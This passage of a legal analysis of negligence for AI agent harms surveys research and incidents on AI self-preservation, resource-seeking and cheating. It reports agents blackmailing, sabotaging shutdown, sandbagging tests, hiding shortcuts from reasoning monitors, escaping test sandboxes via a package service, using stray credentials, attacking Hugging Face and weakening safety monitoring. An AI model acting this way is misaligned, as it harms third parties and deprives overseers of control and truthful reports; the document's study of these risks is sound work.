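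The researchers also tested the possible causes separately. When they removed the conflicting goal but kept the threat of replacement, Claude Opus 4 still blackmailed in 86 percent of runs, while GPT-4.1's rate fell to about zero. With neither a threat nor a conflict, no model blackmailed anyone, so the blackmail was self-preserving behavior. In another scenario, every model leaked confidential documents to a rival company at least occasionally because this served its assigned goal. Those leaks were not self-preserving, since the emails guaranteed that the model would stay in service.

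Direct instructions reduced harmful behavior less than one might expect. When the researchers told Claude Opus 4 not to use people's personal affairs as leverage and not to disclose confidential information, its blackmail rate fell from 96 to 37 percent and its leak rate from 96 to 75 percent. A developer that relied only on written instructions after June 2025 would have to explain why it expected better results.

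Anthropic also tried a more extreme version, in which a model could avoid replacement by canceling an emergency alert for an executive trapped in a server room. Seven of the ten models in the results canceled the alert in more than half of their runs. This is one of the few experiments involving bodily injury, which the patient must show was foreseeable. But Anthropic called the scenario extremely contrived, and an agent that deliberately leaves someone to die has little in common with one that overloads a server, so evidence about outages would help the patient more.

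Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behavior, tested a simpler situation in 2025. Partway through a series of math problems, a model was told that asking for the next one would shut down its machine. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown so that it could finish, sometimes even when it had been instructed to allow the shutdown.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, published that July, recreated this setup and varied the wording. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied immediately with the shutdown in the following shares of 1,000 runs:

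- 7 percent when the instructions did not mention a shutdown in advance
- 84 percent when they told the model to comply with one
- 100 percent when they added that the shutdown took priority over everything else, including the math

Compliance stayed at 100 percent even when the researchers told the model that a newer one would replace it. With the clearest wording, o3 and o4-mini also did not resist in any of their 500 runs each. The 7 percent figure exaggerates the original problem, because Google DeepMind counted anything short of immediate compliance as a failure, including looking through the files or trying to submit answers early, while Palisade counted only successful sabotage. In Palisade's own follow-up, clearer instructions reduced the sabotage but did not end it, and Google DeepMind confirmed that Palisade's wording worked less well than its own.

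Google DeepMind's researchers concluded that the model was trying to finish what it took to be its main task. They saw this as a risk of accidents caused by unclear instructions, not as good evidence that the model had its own agenda. A commenter objected that instrumental convergence predicts that a model will avoid shutdown to finish a task, and that the explicit instruction had merely outweighed that reasoning. In reply, one of the researchers accepted this only for the task at hand and saw no evidence of a general tendency toward self-preservation.

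A court would not have to settle that argument. Negligence law is mostly about accidents, and the harm to the patient is the same whether the agent kept running to preserve itself or to clear the backlog. Google DeepMind's result is more relevant to breach. If a sentence or two of instructions can remove the behavior, a careful developer would include those instructions or tell its customers to. A developer that gave clear advice on wording could shift some of the blame to a shipping company that ignored it, but a developer that gave no advice should have expected some customers to write ambiguous instructions.

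### Shortcuts in ordinary work

The May 2026 experiment by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues is the closest to the clinic case. They gave agents seven tasks of the kind a company might assign. Each task had an approved procedure and a shortcut that was usually against the rules, such as running a computing job through someone else's account, moving cloud credits from another team's budget, or tampering with the controls that were about to shut down a machine. Across 1,680 runs with ten models, agents took the shortcut 86 times, or 5.1 percent.

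Three tasks accounted for 73 of those 86 cases: moving the credits, overriding a maintenance stop, and keeping a machine running past its scheduled removal. Using somebody else's account, which most resembles the stray credential in the clinic case, was not among them. The evidence is therefore stronger for self-preserving behavior and for taking other people's budgets than for using their accounts.

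Agents took the shortcut most often when they had no permitted way to finish. Blocking the approved procedure raised the number of cases from 4 to 37 out of 210. Stressing the task's importance made no difference. When the rules allowed the shortcut, agents used it less if it did not help with the task, which suggests they took it partly because it was useful. A review of the records confirmed that in 83 cases the agent had taken the shortcut to complete its task. In 74 of these it had tried the approved procedure first, and in 69 it had already opened a document setting out the limits. The agent in the clinic case is in a similar position, with a backlog to clear and too little capacity. Any developer can expect some customers' agents to be left with no permitted way to finish a task.

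*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, November 2026) reports the broadest recent test. In it, a simulated person asks an agent to make a decision about itself, such as whether to accept a shutdown, report its own mistake or give up some of its access. Agents showed self-preservation in 26.4 percent of 6,944 runs with 15 models. In 70 percent of those cases, or about 18 percent of all runs, the step the person needed never happened.

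Agents resisted most often when asked to give up access or computing power, doing so in 69 percent of the relevant runs. This behavior falls somewhere between self-preserving and resource-seeking, because the agents were keeping resources rather than obtaining them. Shutdown decisions, which earlier researchers had studied most, ranked near the middle of the nine kinds of decision in how often agents resisted.

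The 26.4 percent includes behavior that a court might regard as harmless or even careful. Zhang and colleagues counted agents that objected mildly and then complied, as well as agents that handed the decision back to the person, which Claude Haiku 5.5 did in 43 percent of its cases. But about half of all cases received the highest severity rating, meaning the agent refused the step or defeated it. In 35 percent of cases, the agent promised to take the step and never did. If the agent in the clinic case did this, the shipping company could have read the agent's messages and believed it was about to stop.

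Agents gave deliberately wrong answers on a knowledge test in 24 percent of runs when a high score would lead to their deletion, and in 5 percent when the score had no consequences. Some resistance, however, had little to do with the agent's own survival. A coding agent told to delete its memory resisted in 10 percent of runs, but in 54 percent when the memory held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. Many users would welcome this second kind of resistance, and training a model never to resist would remove it.

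*SurvAIval* and *Instrumental Choices* report different results on whether threatening an agent changes its behavior. Zhang and colleagues found that agents blocked the step in 24 percent of runs when they faced permanent deletion, but in 12 percent when they faced restriction instead. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found that adding a threat to the agent's existence had almost no effect. The two teams measured different behavior in different models, so both may be right. A developer that tested only one kind of situation could easily miss the one that triggers the behavior in its own model.

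*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) asked models whether an AI system should be replaced. Each model answered once in the role of that system and once in the role of its proposed replacement, with the same performance figures both times. A model counted as biased if it recommended itself in both roles. The bias was strongest when the replacement was less than 2 percent better. This is weaker evidence about agents because it records advice rather than actions.

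### Cheating and other related faults

Several prominent results from 2026 measure faults other than self-preservation and resource-seeking. Reward-seeking, which is easily confused with resource-seeking, means doing whatever the model expects its grader to score highly. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, published in July 2026, researchers at Apollo and OpenAI took versions of o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They taught some copies that the grader rewarded finishing the task and others that it rewarded honesty. A late version broke an explicit promise to a supervisor 87 percent of the time when taught that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 percent when taught that it rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent, so the model became more responsive to the grader during training.

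An agent can seek reward without resisting shutdown or taking resources, but one that does whatever gets its task marked as complete has an obvious reason to use a credential it happens to find. Reward seeking and unauthorized access overlap in an example from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos, which the same researchers cite. A model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

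The security company Gray Swan measures cheating in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026. Across 25 scenarios, the share of runs in which agents cheated ranged from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. For a plaintiff, these figures are not a substitute for tests of self-preservation, because Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most often but ranked only ninth out of 15 for self-preservation in *SurvAIval*.

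Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) reports that Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it, a reassuring result about instrumental behavior. In rare cases during training, however, it tried to game its grading. Google also describes a training run that accidentally penalized a model for taking shortcuts when it mentioned them in its written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it left unmentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. A developer that reads only a model's reasoning could mistake the drop in openly discussed shortcuts for an improvement.

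The experiments in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) are harder to classify. In one, an agent in a simulated AI laboratory objected to an experiment, and its team overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11. Kimi K2.6 hid its interference in one run, and the other ten models never did, although some interfered openly. The interference was sabotage over a disagreement, and the agent's own survival was not at stake.

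Another of their experiments comes closer to self-preserving behavior. Claude models judged whether another Claude model had followed its instructions, in cases where it had plainly refused. When the prompt stated that an honest label would help train such refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label 85.6 percent of the time. The rate fell to 16.7 percent when the prompt reversed the effect of the labels. Preventing changes to a system's goals counts as self-preserving, but the judge treated the future models as versions of itself in only some of the written reasoning. Lynch and colleagues also tested whether models would help a dishonest company founder alter records. Helping the founder would be harmful obedience, which has no bearing on whether an agent will exceed its authority.

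### How far the tests resemble real use

Many of these scenarios are artificial, as their designers admit. In its 23 June report on *Agentic Misalignment*, Fortune (2025) quoted Anthropic's statement that it had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm". The emails in the scenario implied that honest persuasion had already failed and that nobody else could intervene. The researchers had also revised the scenario repeatedly to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. Summerfield and colleagues argued that such a test reveals little about how often a model would behave this way in a less contrived situation.

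Two findings partly answer the objection that the blackmail scenario was contrived. Models from other developers also resorted to blackmail, although nobody had adjusted the scenario to suit them. Agents also broke the rules in *Instrumental Choices*, whose tasks involved no affairs or dying executives, but they did so at a rate of 5.1 percent, far below the 96 percent in the blackmail experiment. The two experiments measured different things with different models, but the results suggest that contrived scenarios exaggerate how often the behavior occurs, though it can also occur without them.

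Summerfield and colleagues also objected to treating a model's response to conflicting instructions as sinister. If researchers tell a model to recommend one dessert and also tell it that another is better, it may waver between them, and nobody would consider that a threat. Summerfield's group suspected that some shutdown tests measured the same kind of wavering, and Google DeepMind's results support that suspicion. Such wavering could still do damage if the model had access to a company's servers.

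Another problem is that models often recognize tests. In a third of the runs where Gemini 2.5 Pro did not comply with the shutdown at once, its written reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. When the model was told beforehand to comply, there were far fewer such failures, but its reasoning included this possibility in 89 percent of them. A developer could argue that the model was treating the shutdown as part of a game and would behave differently in real use.

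A model might behave worse in real use than in a test, which is a difficulty for the developer. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether its situation was real, it blackmailed the executive in 55.1 percent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it stated that it was in a test. Other results suggest a smaller effect. In *SurvAIval*, Kimi K3 wrote in 95 percent of its runs that the situation was probably a test, but still showed self-preservation in 29 percent. In the laboratory sabotage scenario, the model that most often hid its interference also most often wrote that it suspected a test. The effect seems to vary from model to model, so a court should not treat a laboratory rate as either an upper or a lower limit on the rate in real use.

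*Lessons from a Chimp* takes its title from research in the 1960s and 1970s on whether apes could learn language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, and researchers took this as evidence of real language without checking how often such combinations arose by chance. Summerfield and colleagues saw a similar reliance on anecdotes in AI research. In one famous story, GPT-4 hired a worker online and falsely claimed to be blind so that the worker would solve a puzzle for it, but a researcher had suggested the hiring site and done the browsing. Summerfield and colleagues also criticized the lack of control conditions and the use of words such as "pretending" that imply human beliefs and desires.

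This criticism was fair for much of the work before mid-2025, though Anthropic's experiment did have a control condition. Researchers have since addressed much of it. Zhang and colleagues define self-preservation by what an agent does, without making claims about its intentions, and use fixed rules to check whether the requested step happened. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues score the final state of the computer system and compare matched versions of each task. The objection to human terms also matters less in a negligence case, because foreseeability does not depend on why an agent acts as it does, just as a dog's owner can foresee a bite without knowing why the dog bites. But an expert could easily mislead a jury by saying that a model wanted to live, and a developer would have good grounds to ask the judge to exclude that testimony.

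### What a measured rate can prove

In court, these experiments are most useful for establishing when a developer could have known about these behaviors. From June 2025, a large developer could hardly deny knowing that leading models sometimes take harmful action to avoid replacement, since Anthropic had published the results and the business press had covered them. From May 2026, published results also showed agents breaking rules to get resources in fairly ordinary work. A developer that released its agent in June 2026 could therefore have known about both behaviors, and the case against it would be stronger if its own model was among those tested.

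An experimental rate is only one part of the probability that a customer's agent will hurt someone, which also depends on how often agents encounter the relevant situation and how often the resulting behavior does damage. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues warn that their results could mislead anyone who used them to estimate risk in actual use. Suppose one run in 10,000 leaves an agent with no permitted way to finish and an easy shortcut, and the agent takes such shortcuts 5 percent of the time. It would then break the rules once in 200,000 runs, or five times a day if customers ran it a million times a day. Most of those incidents would probably harm nobody. An experiment can measure only the 5 percent, which may itself change with the task, and the other numbers would have to come from the developer's records.

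The patient's lawyers should therefore offer the experiments mainly to prove what the developer knew or should have known, because using them to calculate the risk of injury would invite an objection under *Joiner*.

A clean test record does not rule out the behavior. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut in 168 runs each of *Instrumental Choices*, but a model with a true rate of 2 percent would still have about a 3 percent chance of producing the same record. A 2 percent rate would be a serious problem in a heavily used agent. A developer that relies on a clean result would need to show that it ran enough tests and that they covered the situations its customers' agents were likely to encounter.

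### Why differences between models matter

Rates of misbehavior vary far too much among capable models for a developer to argue that the behavior was unavoidable, much as shipyard employers had treated deafness as part of the job.

| Test | What it measured | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, main blackmail scenario | Self-preserving behavior | About 0% (Llama 4 Maverick) | 96% (Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
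| Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues | Self-preserving and resource-seeking behavior, and similar shortcuts | 0% (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5) | 17.3% (Gemini 3 Flash) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Self-preserving behavior | 4% (Gemini 4 Argon) | 64% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
| Gray Swan | Cheating | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |

A low rate of self-preserving or resource-seeking behavior in one model suggests that a developer can build a capable system that seldom behaves this way. In *Instrumental Choices*, two models faced the same budget shortfall with no approved way to fix it. GLM-5.1 took credits from another team. GPT-5.5 took the safer course of reporting the shortfall and leaving the task unfinished, which most customers would prefer to an intrusion.

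A developer's expert would point out weaknesses in this comparison. A model may score well because it is not capable enough to misbehave. A scenario built around one company's models may also miss the situations in which another company's models misbehave, which is why Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by their rates of misbehavior. A competitor's low rate also does not prove that this developer knew how to achieve the same.

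Comparing models from the same developer partly answers the last point. Claude Haiku 5.5 showed self-preservation in 61 percent of its *SurvAIval* runs, while Claude Opus 5.5, also from Anthropic, had one of the lowest rates. The gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon is just as striking, but Argon is newer, so its rate shows what Google could do by October 2026, not when it released the older model. Anthropic has likewise reported substantial progress on its original blackmail tests. In US federal courts, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence bars plaintiffs from using improvements made after an injury to prove negligence, but they may use them to show that a precaution was feasible if the defendant disputes that.

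Experiments that change the conditions for a single model are better evidence that a developer could have avoided the fault, because they rule out differences in capability. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reran their three worst tasks on the two Gemini models with the approved procedure blocked, and the agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Reminding the agent of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18, and so did giving it an approved way to report that it was stuck. The samples are small, and the reduction was greater for one model than for the other. But both measures are easy to implement, and a developer could have tried them before release.

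## Incidents in which AI agents reached real systems

In 2026, AI agents began acting against real companies in ways that researchers had already seen in tests with simulated companies. Most of the known cases happened during developers' own tests. The largest is the July intrusion into Hugging Face. Published accounts of it are detailed enough to show what OpenAI's agents did, why they did it, and how much warning OpenAI had.

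### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which an agent must break into software through a particular weakness. As proof, the agent retrieves a hidden string of text called a flag. OpenAI switched off some safeguards to measure its models' full abilities. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another, but they could download software packages through an internal service that was connected to the internet.

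The exercises included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some may have no solution. From July 8, agents stuck on such tasks exploited flaws in the package service to reach the internet. They also used the service to leave messages for other agents. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated with the research group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents used this message board and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

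On July 10 an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials exposed in a public dataset and posted them on the board. By the next afternoon, agents were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. They eventually ran code on 41 of them, and they went from the first server to administrator-level control in several parts of the network in less than 13 hours.

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 individual actions between July 9 and 13, according to its own summary, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces. Most of them failed (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). Some reports misleadingly describe these actions as over 17,000 attacks.

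The agents opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the test, and read some records of search queries. They downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, databases and internal messaging. They also copied some private data into public datasets. Hugging Face found no tampering with the models it hosts for the public. One of its employees said publicly that the agents had run every destructive cloud command only as a simulation. Forlini adds that OpenAI's agents got into four accounts on four other services.

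Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, through its monitoring, and published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day OpenAI, a customer, contacted Hugging Face to find out whether its own data was safe. OpenAI received its own alert on July 19, when agents were already breaking into its research systems. On July 20 the two companies compared stolen credentials and realized that they were investigating the same agents. OpenAI told the public the next day.

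For a negligence claim, the two months before the intrusion matter at least as much:

- May 8: an agent filling in a spreadsheet could not open some linked files, so it tried to get to the internet by attacking the package service. It failed.
- May 12: an agent that needed a protein database file left a note in the package service asking other agents for it.
- May 26: agents reached the internet and used exposed Hugging Face credentials. Around this time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access.
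- June 27: a security alert led responders to ExploitGym agents that were using the package service as a message board and a way into the network. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.
- July 5: after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the package service. OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found and resumed testing on July 7.

The agents were back on the internet within a day. OpenAI has acknowledged that it should have responded earlier to some of these signals, and has said that the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not recognize their significance. That explanation has limited legal value, because US courts generally treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work. OpenAI's better argument is that it assembled much of this chronology in August, by searching old records with improved tools. The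 logs recorded the May 8 attempt at the time, but employees may not have read the entry.

The spreadsheet and the protein file could help a plaintiff because nobody had asked the agents in May to hack anything. A developer defending a claim about a released product would argue that the Hugging Face agents, by contrast, attacked computers because that was their task.

### What the agents were after

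METR found that the agents went into Hugging Face mainly for clues about how to fool the test's scoring program, whereas Hugging Face concluded that they wanted to steal the answers. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, the agents had a way to generate the correct flag for any exercise within four hours. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and inferred from it that the scoring program would check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the intrusion could not have raised their scores.

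Some agents stopped working on their own exercises altogether. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes them as pursuing access, information and credentials that might be "instrumentally useful to the collective". This behavior very closely matches the theory's prediction about resources.

The incident fits poorly with the prediction about self-preservation. Several agents deliberately ended their own runs, or risked wrecking them, so that others could learn how the scoring program reacted. The agents also created hidden administrator accounts and rebuilt the message board after OpenAI wiped it, but these actions protected their access and did not keep any particular agent running.

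Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unauthorized, and most joined anyway. One paused over this until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few refused to take part. At least 7 percent of the records METR examined contained faked command results. As far as METR could tell, the agents were trying to deceive the scoring program and rarely tried to deceive the people at OpenAI.

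### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. It reported three incidents on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and added a fourth in September. The same outside partner had built all four exercises. In each, Claude was told to break into a fictional target and that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access.

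- Claude Opus 4.6 (January 2026, an early version): the agent broke into third-party systems after it had been unable to abort its task.
- Claude Opus 4.7: the fictional target had the same name as a real company. In four runs the agent attacked the real one, taking credentials and reaching several hundred rows of customer or business data. It recognized that the company was real and carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5: the agent published a booby-trapped software package on PyPI, a public library that programmers everywhere use. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour. The agent used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
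- An unreleased research model: unable to reach its target, the agent scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it concluded that the company was real.

The Mythos 5 case contains the clearest resource-seeking behavior. The agent needed an email address to publish the package, and it needed a phone number to get the address, so it tried to use other people's payment credentials and to find cryptocurrency. Both attempts failed, and it found a free email provider instead.

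In July, Anthropic called the first three incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure. After more tests, it revised that view in September and now attributes the incidents to recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning that the models explained away signs that they were on the real internet. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model behaved much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task, and no attempt by a model to copy itself elsewhere or hide what it had done.

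### Other cases

The UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident on 4 August 2026, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet during a government test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so a configuration error does not explain this incident.

OpenAI has published a growing list of other cases. Fortune counted 19 by mid-October, most from May or June. The AI Incident Database, a public catalog, links to OpenAI's post on harm to third parties. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. Information Age reported in November that the government did not learn of the breach until September, and that the prime minister considered its direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". In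 October OpenAI also described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. According to ABC News, OpenAI thought over-persistence was a possible cause but had no satisfying explanation.

Meta and Google have each confirmed that a model entered real companies' systems during testing. CNN reported the Meta case in August 2026, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems.

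*Let It Flow*, a technical report from December 2025, describes an agent called ROME, trained by a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba. A firewall alert led the team to discover that the agent had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and diverted processors to mining cryptocurrency. Nobody had prompted it to do either. The team called this an instrumental side effect of training, but its short account doesn't let outsiders rule out other causes, such as a human intruder.

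The case most like the clinic's happened at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. In April 2026 it was using Cursor, a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task. According to the founder, Jer Crane, the agent ran into a credentials problem, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume. This destroyed the production database and the backups in nine seconds, and rental businesses that relied on PocketOS could not find their customers' bookings. The agent wrote afterward that it had guessed the deletion would affect only a test system. Crane blamed Cursor's safeguards and the hosting company, whose token gave far more access than its intended job required.

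| Incident | Behavior | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Resource-seeking | Internal test |
| Claude Mythos 5, PyPI | Resource-seeking | Internal test |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Neither: mainly an attack on the wrong target | Internal test |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's research model | Probably resource-seeking | Internal tests |
| Australian Medicare portal | Probably resource-seeking | Apparently internal |
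| OpenAI's weakened monitoring | Neither, though close to self-preserving | Apparently internal |
| Meta and Google | Probably resource-seeking | Internal tests |
| ROME | Resource-seeking, if the team's account is right | Training |
| PocketOS | Resource-seeking (the token); the deletion was neither | Deployed product |

Some of these labels are debatable. Breaking into a computer is instrumental when it is a step toward another goal, but in Anthropic's exercises it was also the assigned task. Opus 4.7 did what its instructions described, but to a company that was not the intended target.

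None of the cases is clearly self-preserving. Weakening a monitoring system makes it harder for people to intervene, but nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the agents did it to stay in operation. The incidents provide their strongest evidence on agents' use of stray credentials, where the controlled experiments were weak, and add almost nothing on resistance to shutdown. In the clinic case, the incidents would help the patient prove that the developer should have expected the agent to take the server capacity. The patient would have to rely on the experiments to prove that the developer should have expected the agent to block the attempt to stop it.

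### Instrumental reasoning, persistence or misconfiguration

Developers have offered three main explanations for these incidents. An agent may take access because it is useful (instrumental reasoning), it may keep pursuing a task when it should stop (over-persistence), or somebody may have set up its environment incorrectly (misconfiguration). More than one explanation can apply to the same incident.

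Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, but misconfiguration explains only how its agents got online, not what they did there. A wrong network setting is also a common human mistake, so a developer that pleads misconfiguration in a negligence case comes close to admitting that it or its testing partner was careless.

The evidence for over-persistence is good in the Hugging Face case. Exercises that no model had ever solved made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of those the agents discussed on the message board. Agents were more likely to find the board the longer OpenAI let them work. Training had probably made the over-persistence worse. In one training task, an agent had to set a social media post to a particular time, but the interface didn't allow it. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI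 found that this sort of probing became more common during one of the research model's training runs, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that training may have reinforced the behavior.

Instrumental reasoning is harder to separate from persistence. An agent that keeps going after a failure needs another approach, and seeking more access is nearly always worth trying. The agents' written reasoning is the best evidence of why they wanted more access, but it can be incomplete or self-serving, and Anthropic regretted having relied on it in July. Anthropic's replay experiments are more informative because it changed what the model knew and recorded what the model did next. The results undermined the explanation that Mythos 5 simply did not realize the systems were real, but they did not identify a single root cause.

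Which explanation is right matters mainly for breach and factual cause, because each suggests a different precaution. Better isolation would address a misconfigured network. A way for the agent to report that a task is impossible would help with persistence, and might have prevented the Opus 4.6 incident. If the patient argues that the developer should have provided a way to report this, the developer can reply that its agent would have taken the credential anyway, and the evidence from these incidents may not be good enough to show which of them is right.

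### When an earlier incident gives notice

Plaintiffs commonly use earlier accidents to prove that a product was dangerous, or that the defendant knew it might be. US courts require the earlier event to be substantially similar to the one in the lawsuit, but how similar depends on what the plaintiff is using it to prove. In *Four Corners Helicopters v. Turbomeca* (1992), which concerned a helicopter engine, a federal appeals court said that proving danger takes a high degree of similarity because the evidence bears directly on what the jury must decide. The court required less similarity for evidence that the defendant had notice of the danger. An earlier event can give notice if it would have alerted a reasonable company to the same kind of problem, even if the details differ.

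The event must also have come before the conduct at issue, and the defendant must have known or had reason to know of it. Even then, a judge may exclude evidence of the event under Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence if it would mislead the jury or waste too much time. English judges have more freedom. In *O'Brien v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2005), the House of Lords held that evidence of similar events is admissible in civil cases if it is relevant, although a judge may still exclude it to keep the trial fair and manageable.

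The developer in the clinic case would point out how the Hugging Face incident differed. OpenAI had told its agents to hack, removed safeguards, and let them work for far longer than customers can. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, the agents' tendency to attack outside infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. These differences are strong reasons for a judge to exclude the incident as proof that the released product was dangerous, but weaker reasons to exclude it as proof of notice, because the company would have learned that only its safeguards prevent such behavior.

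PocketOS is much closer to the clinic case in every respect except the blocked stop. It involved a customer's agent, an ordinary task, a stray credential, and disruption to businesses that depended on the system. A much more distant comparison is the Morris worm of 1988, an experimental program that escaped and spread across the early internet, which Schneier on Security likens to the Hugging Face intrusion. The worm put everyone on notice that experiments can escape. But it followed its author's code, so it was no warning that an agent might choose to break into a system. A plaintiff who relied on the worm would be describing the risk as broadly as the trial judge in *Doughty* did.

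The notice rule does not require the earlier event to have happened to the same defendant. Under *Borel*, manufacturers are presumed to know what is known in their field, and public incidents are part of that knowledge. Anthropic's response is good evidence of how a developer should read a competitor's disclosure. Anthropic began its review on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, and found three incidents the next day. Any other large developer would have trouble arguing that OpenAI's announcement gave it no information about its own agents, or that checking would have taken months.

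The same review shows that a developer's records can contain incidents it has not noticed. Anthropic did not discover the January incident until August, so it lacked actual knowledge for seven months. A plaintiff could still argue that it should have known much sooner, because a search of the transcripts was enough to find the incident. Complaints from victims are not a reliable substitute for such searches, since neither of the two affected organizations Anthropic had reached by July 30 had noticed the intrusion.

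Repeated warnings make notice easier to prove, as the judges in *Crawford* suggested when they distinguished one article from a series. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 cases in which major developers' agents acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. Only a few of the incidents described here, chiefly PocketOS and ROME, were public before July 2026, but by September a series of them was public.

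A defendant may also point to a lack of earlier incidents. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious as its four cases. The resulting rate of about one in 120 million is misleadingly low, because most of those runs showed no sign of internet access and so gave the agent no opportunity to reach real systems. Only 9.2 million transcripts looked suspicious enough for a second check, and many of those were harmless.

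### Gaps in the record

The details surprised experts in the field. One of the outside investigators called the Hugging Face attack "an absolutely wild incident" on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Under *Hughes*, a surprising manner of harm does not defeat a claim, but a defendant would certainly quote the remark to argue that the attack was unforeseeable.

Nearly all the evidence also comes from the companies that would be defendants. METR and Redwood Research had six days on OpenAI's premises, OpenAI set the period they could examine, and their remit did not include judging whether its safeguards were adequate. A lawsuit could uncover more, because a court can order a company to hand over records. Little of the evidence concerns released products. The PocketOS incident is the only clear example here, and one customer's account cannot show how often such incidents happen.

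The harm in these incidents was mainly to data, credentials and the time of the people who cleaned up. None is known to have physically injured anyone, and no court is known to have decided a claim by someone physically hurt because an agent gained unauthorized access or resisted a shutdown. The incidents therefore help the patient prove that agents get into other companies' servers, but not that people get hurt when servers fail.

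## What developers have written about their own systems

A developer's own documents can prove what it actually knew, so the patient doesn't have to show what the developer should have learned from other companies' incidents. Large AI developers publish many such documents. A system card describes a model's abilities, tests and known faults. A safety framework lists the dangerous abilities a company will test for and what it will do if it finds them.

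### System cards and safety frameworks

OpenAI wrote in its March 2023 system card for GPT-4 that the best plans for most objectives involve seeking power, and it cited theorems by Turner and colleagues. Having cited this theory, OpenAI cannot easily claim to be unaware of it. But OpenAI also reported that an outside group had tested early versions of GPT-4 and found them ineffective at copying themselves and acquiring resources. That result supported the belief that the theory did not yet apply to its products.

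This belief was harder to defend after September 2024, when OpenAI published the system card for its o1 models. In one hacking exercise, the computer o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a misconfigured control service, and used it to start a new copy of the target that printed the answer. OpenAI considered this harmless and close to ordinary troubleshooting, but wrote that it reflected "key elements of instrumental convergence and power seeking" because the model had gathered more resources when its goal proved impossible. The agent in the clinic case did much the same when it ran short of capacity.

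In the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, published on 19 September 2023, Anthropic described a possible future model that could copy itself, accumulate resources and avoid shutdown in the real world. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported that every version it had tested could act inappropriately to preserve itself when researchers put it in extreme situations. Google DeepMind's framework of May 2024 covered models that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of themselves on rented hardware. In September 2025 the company extended it to models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down.

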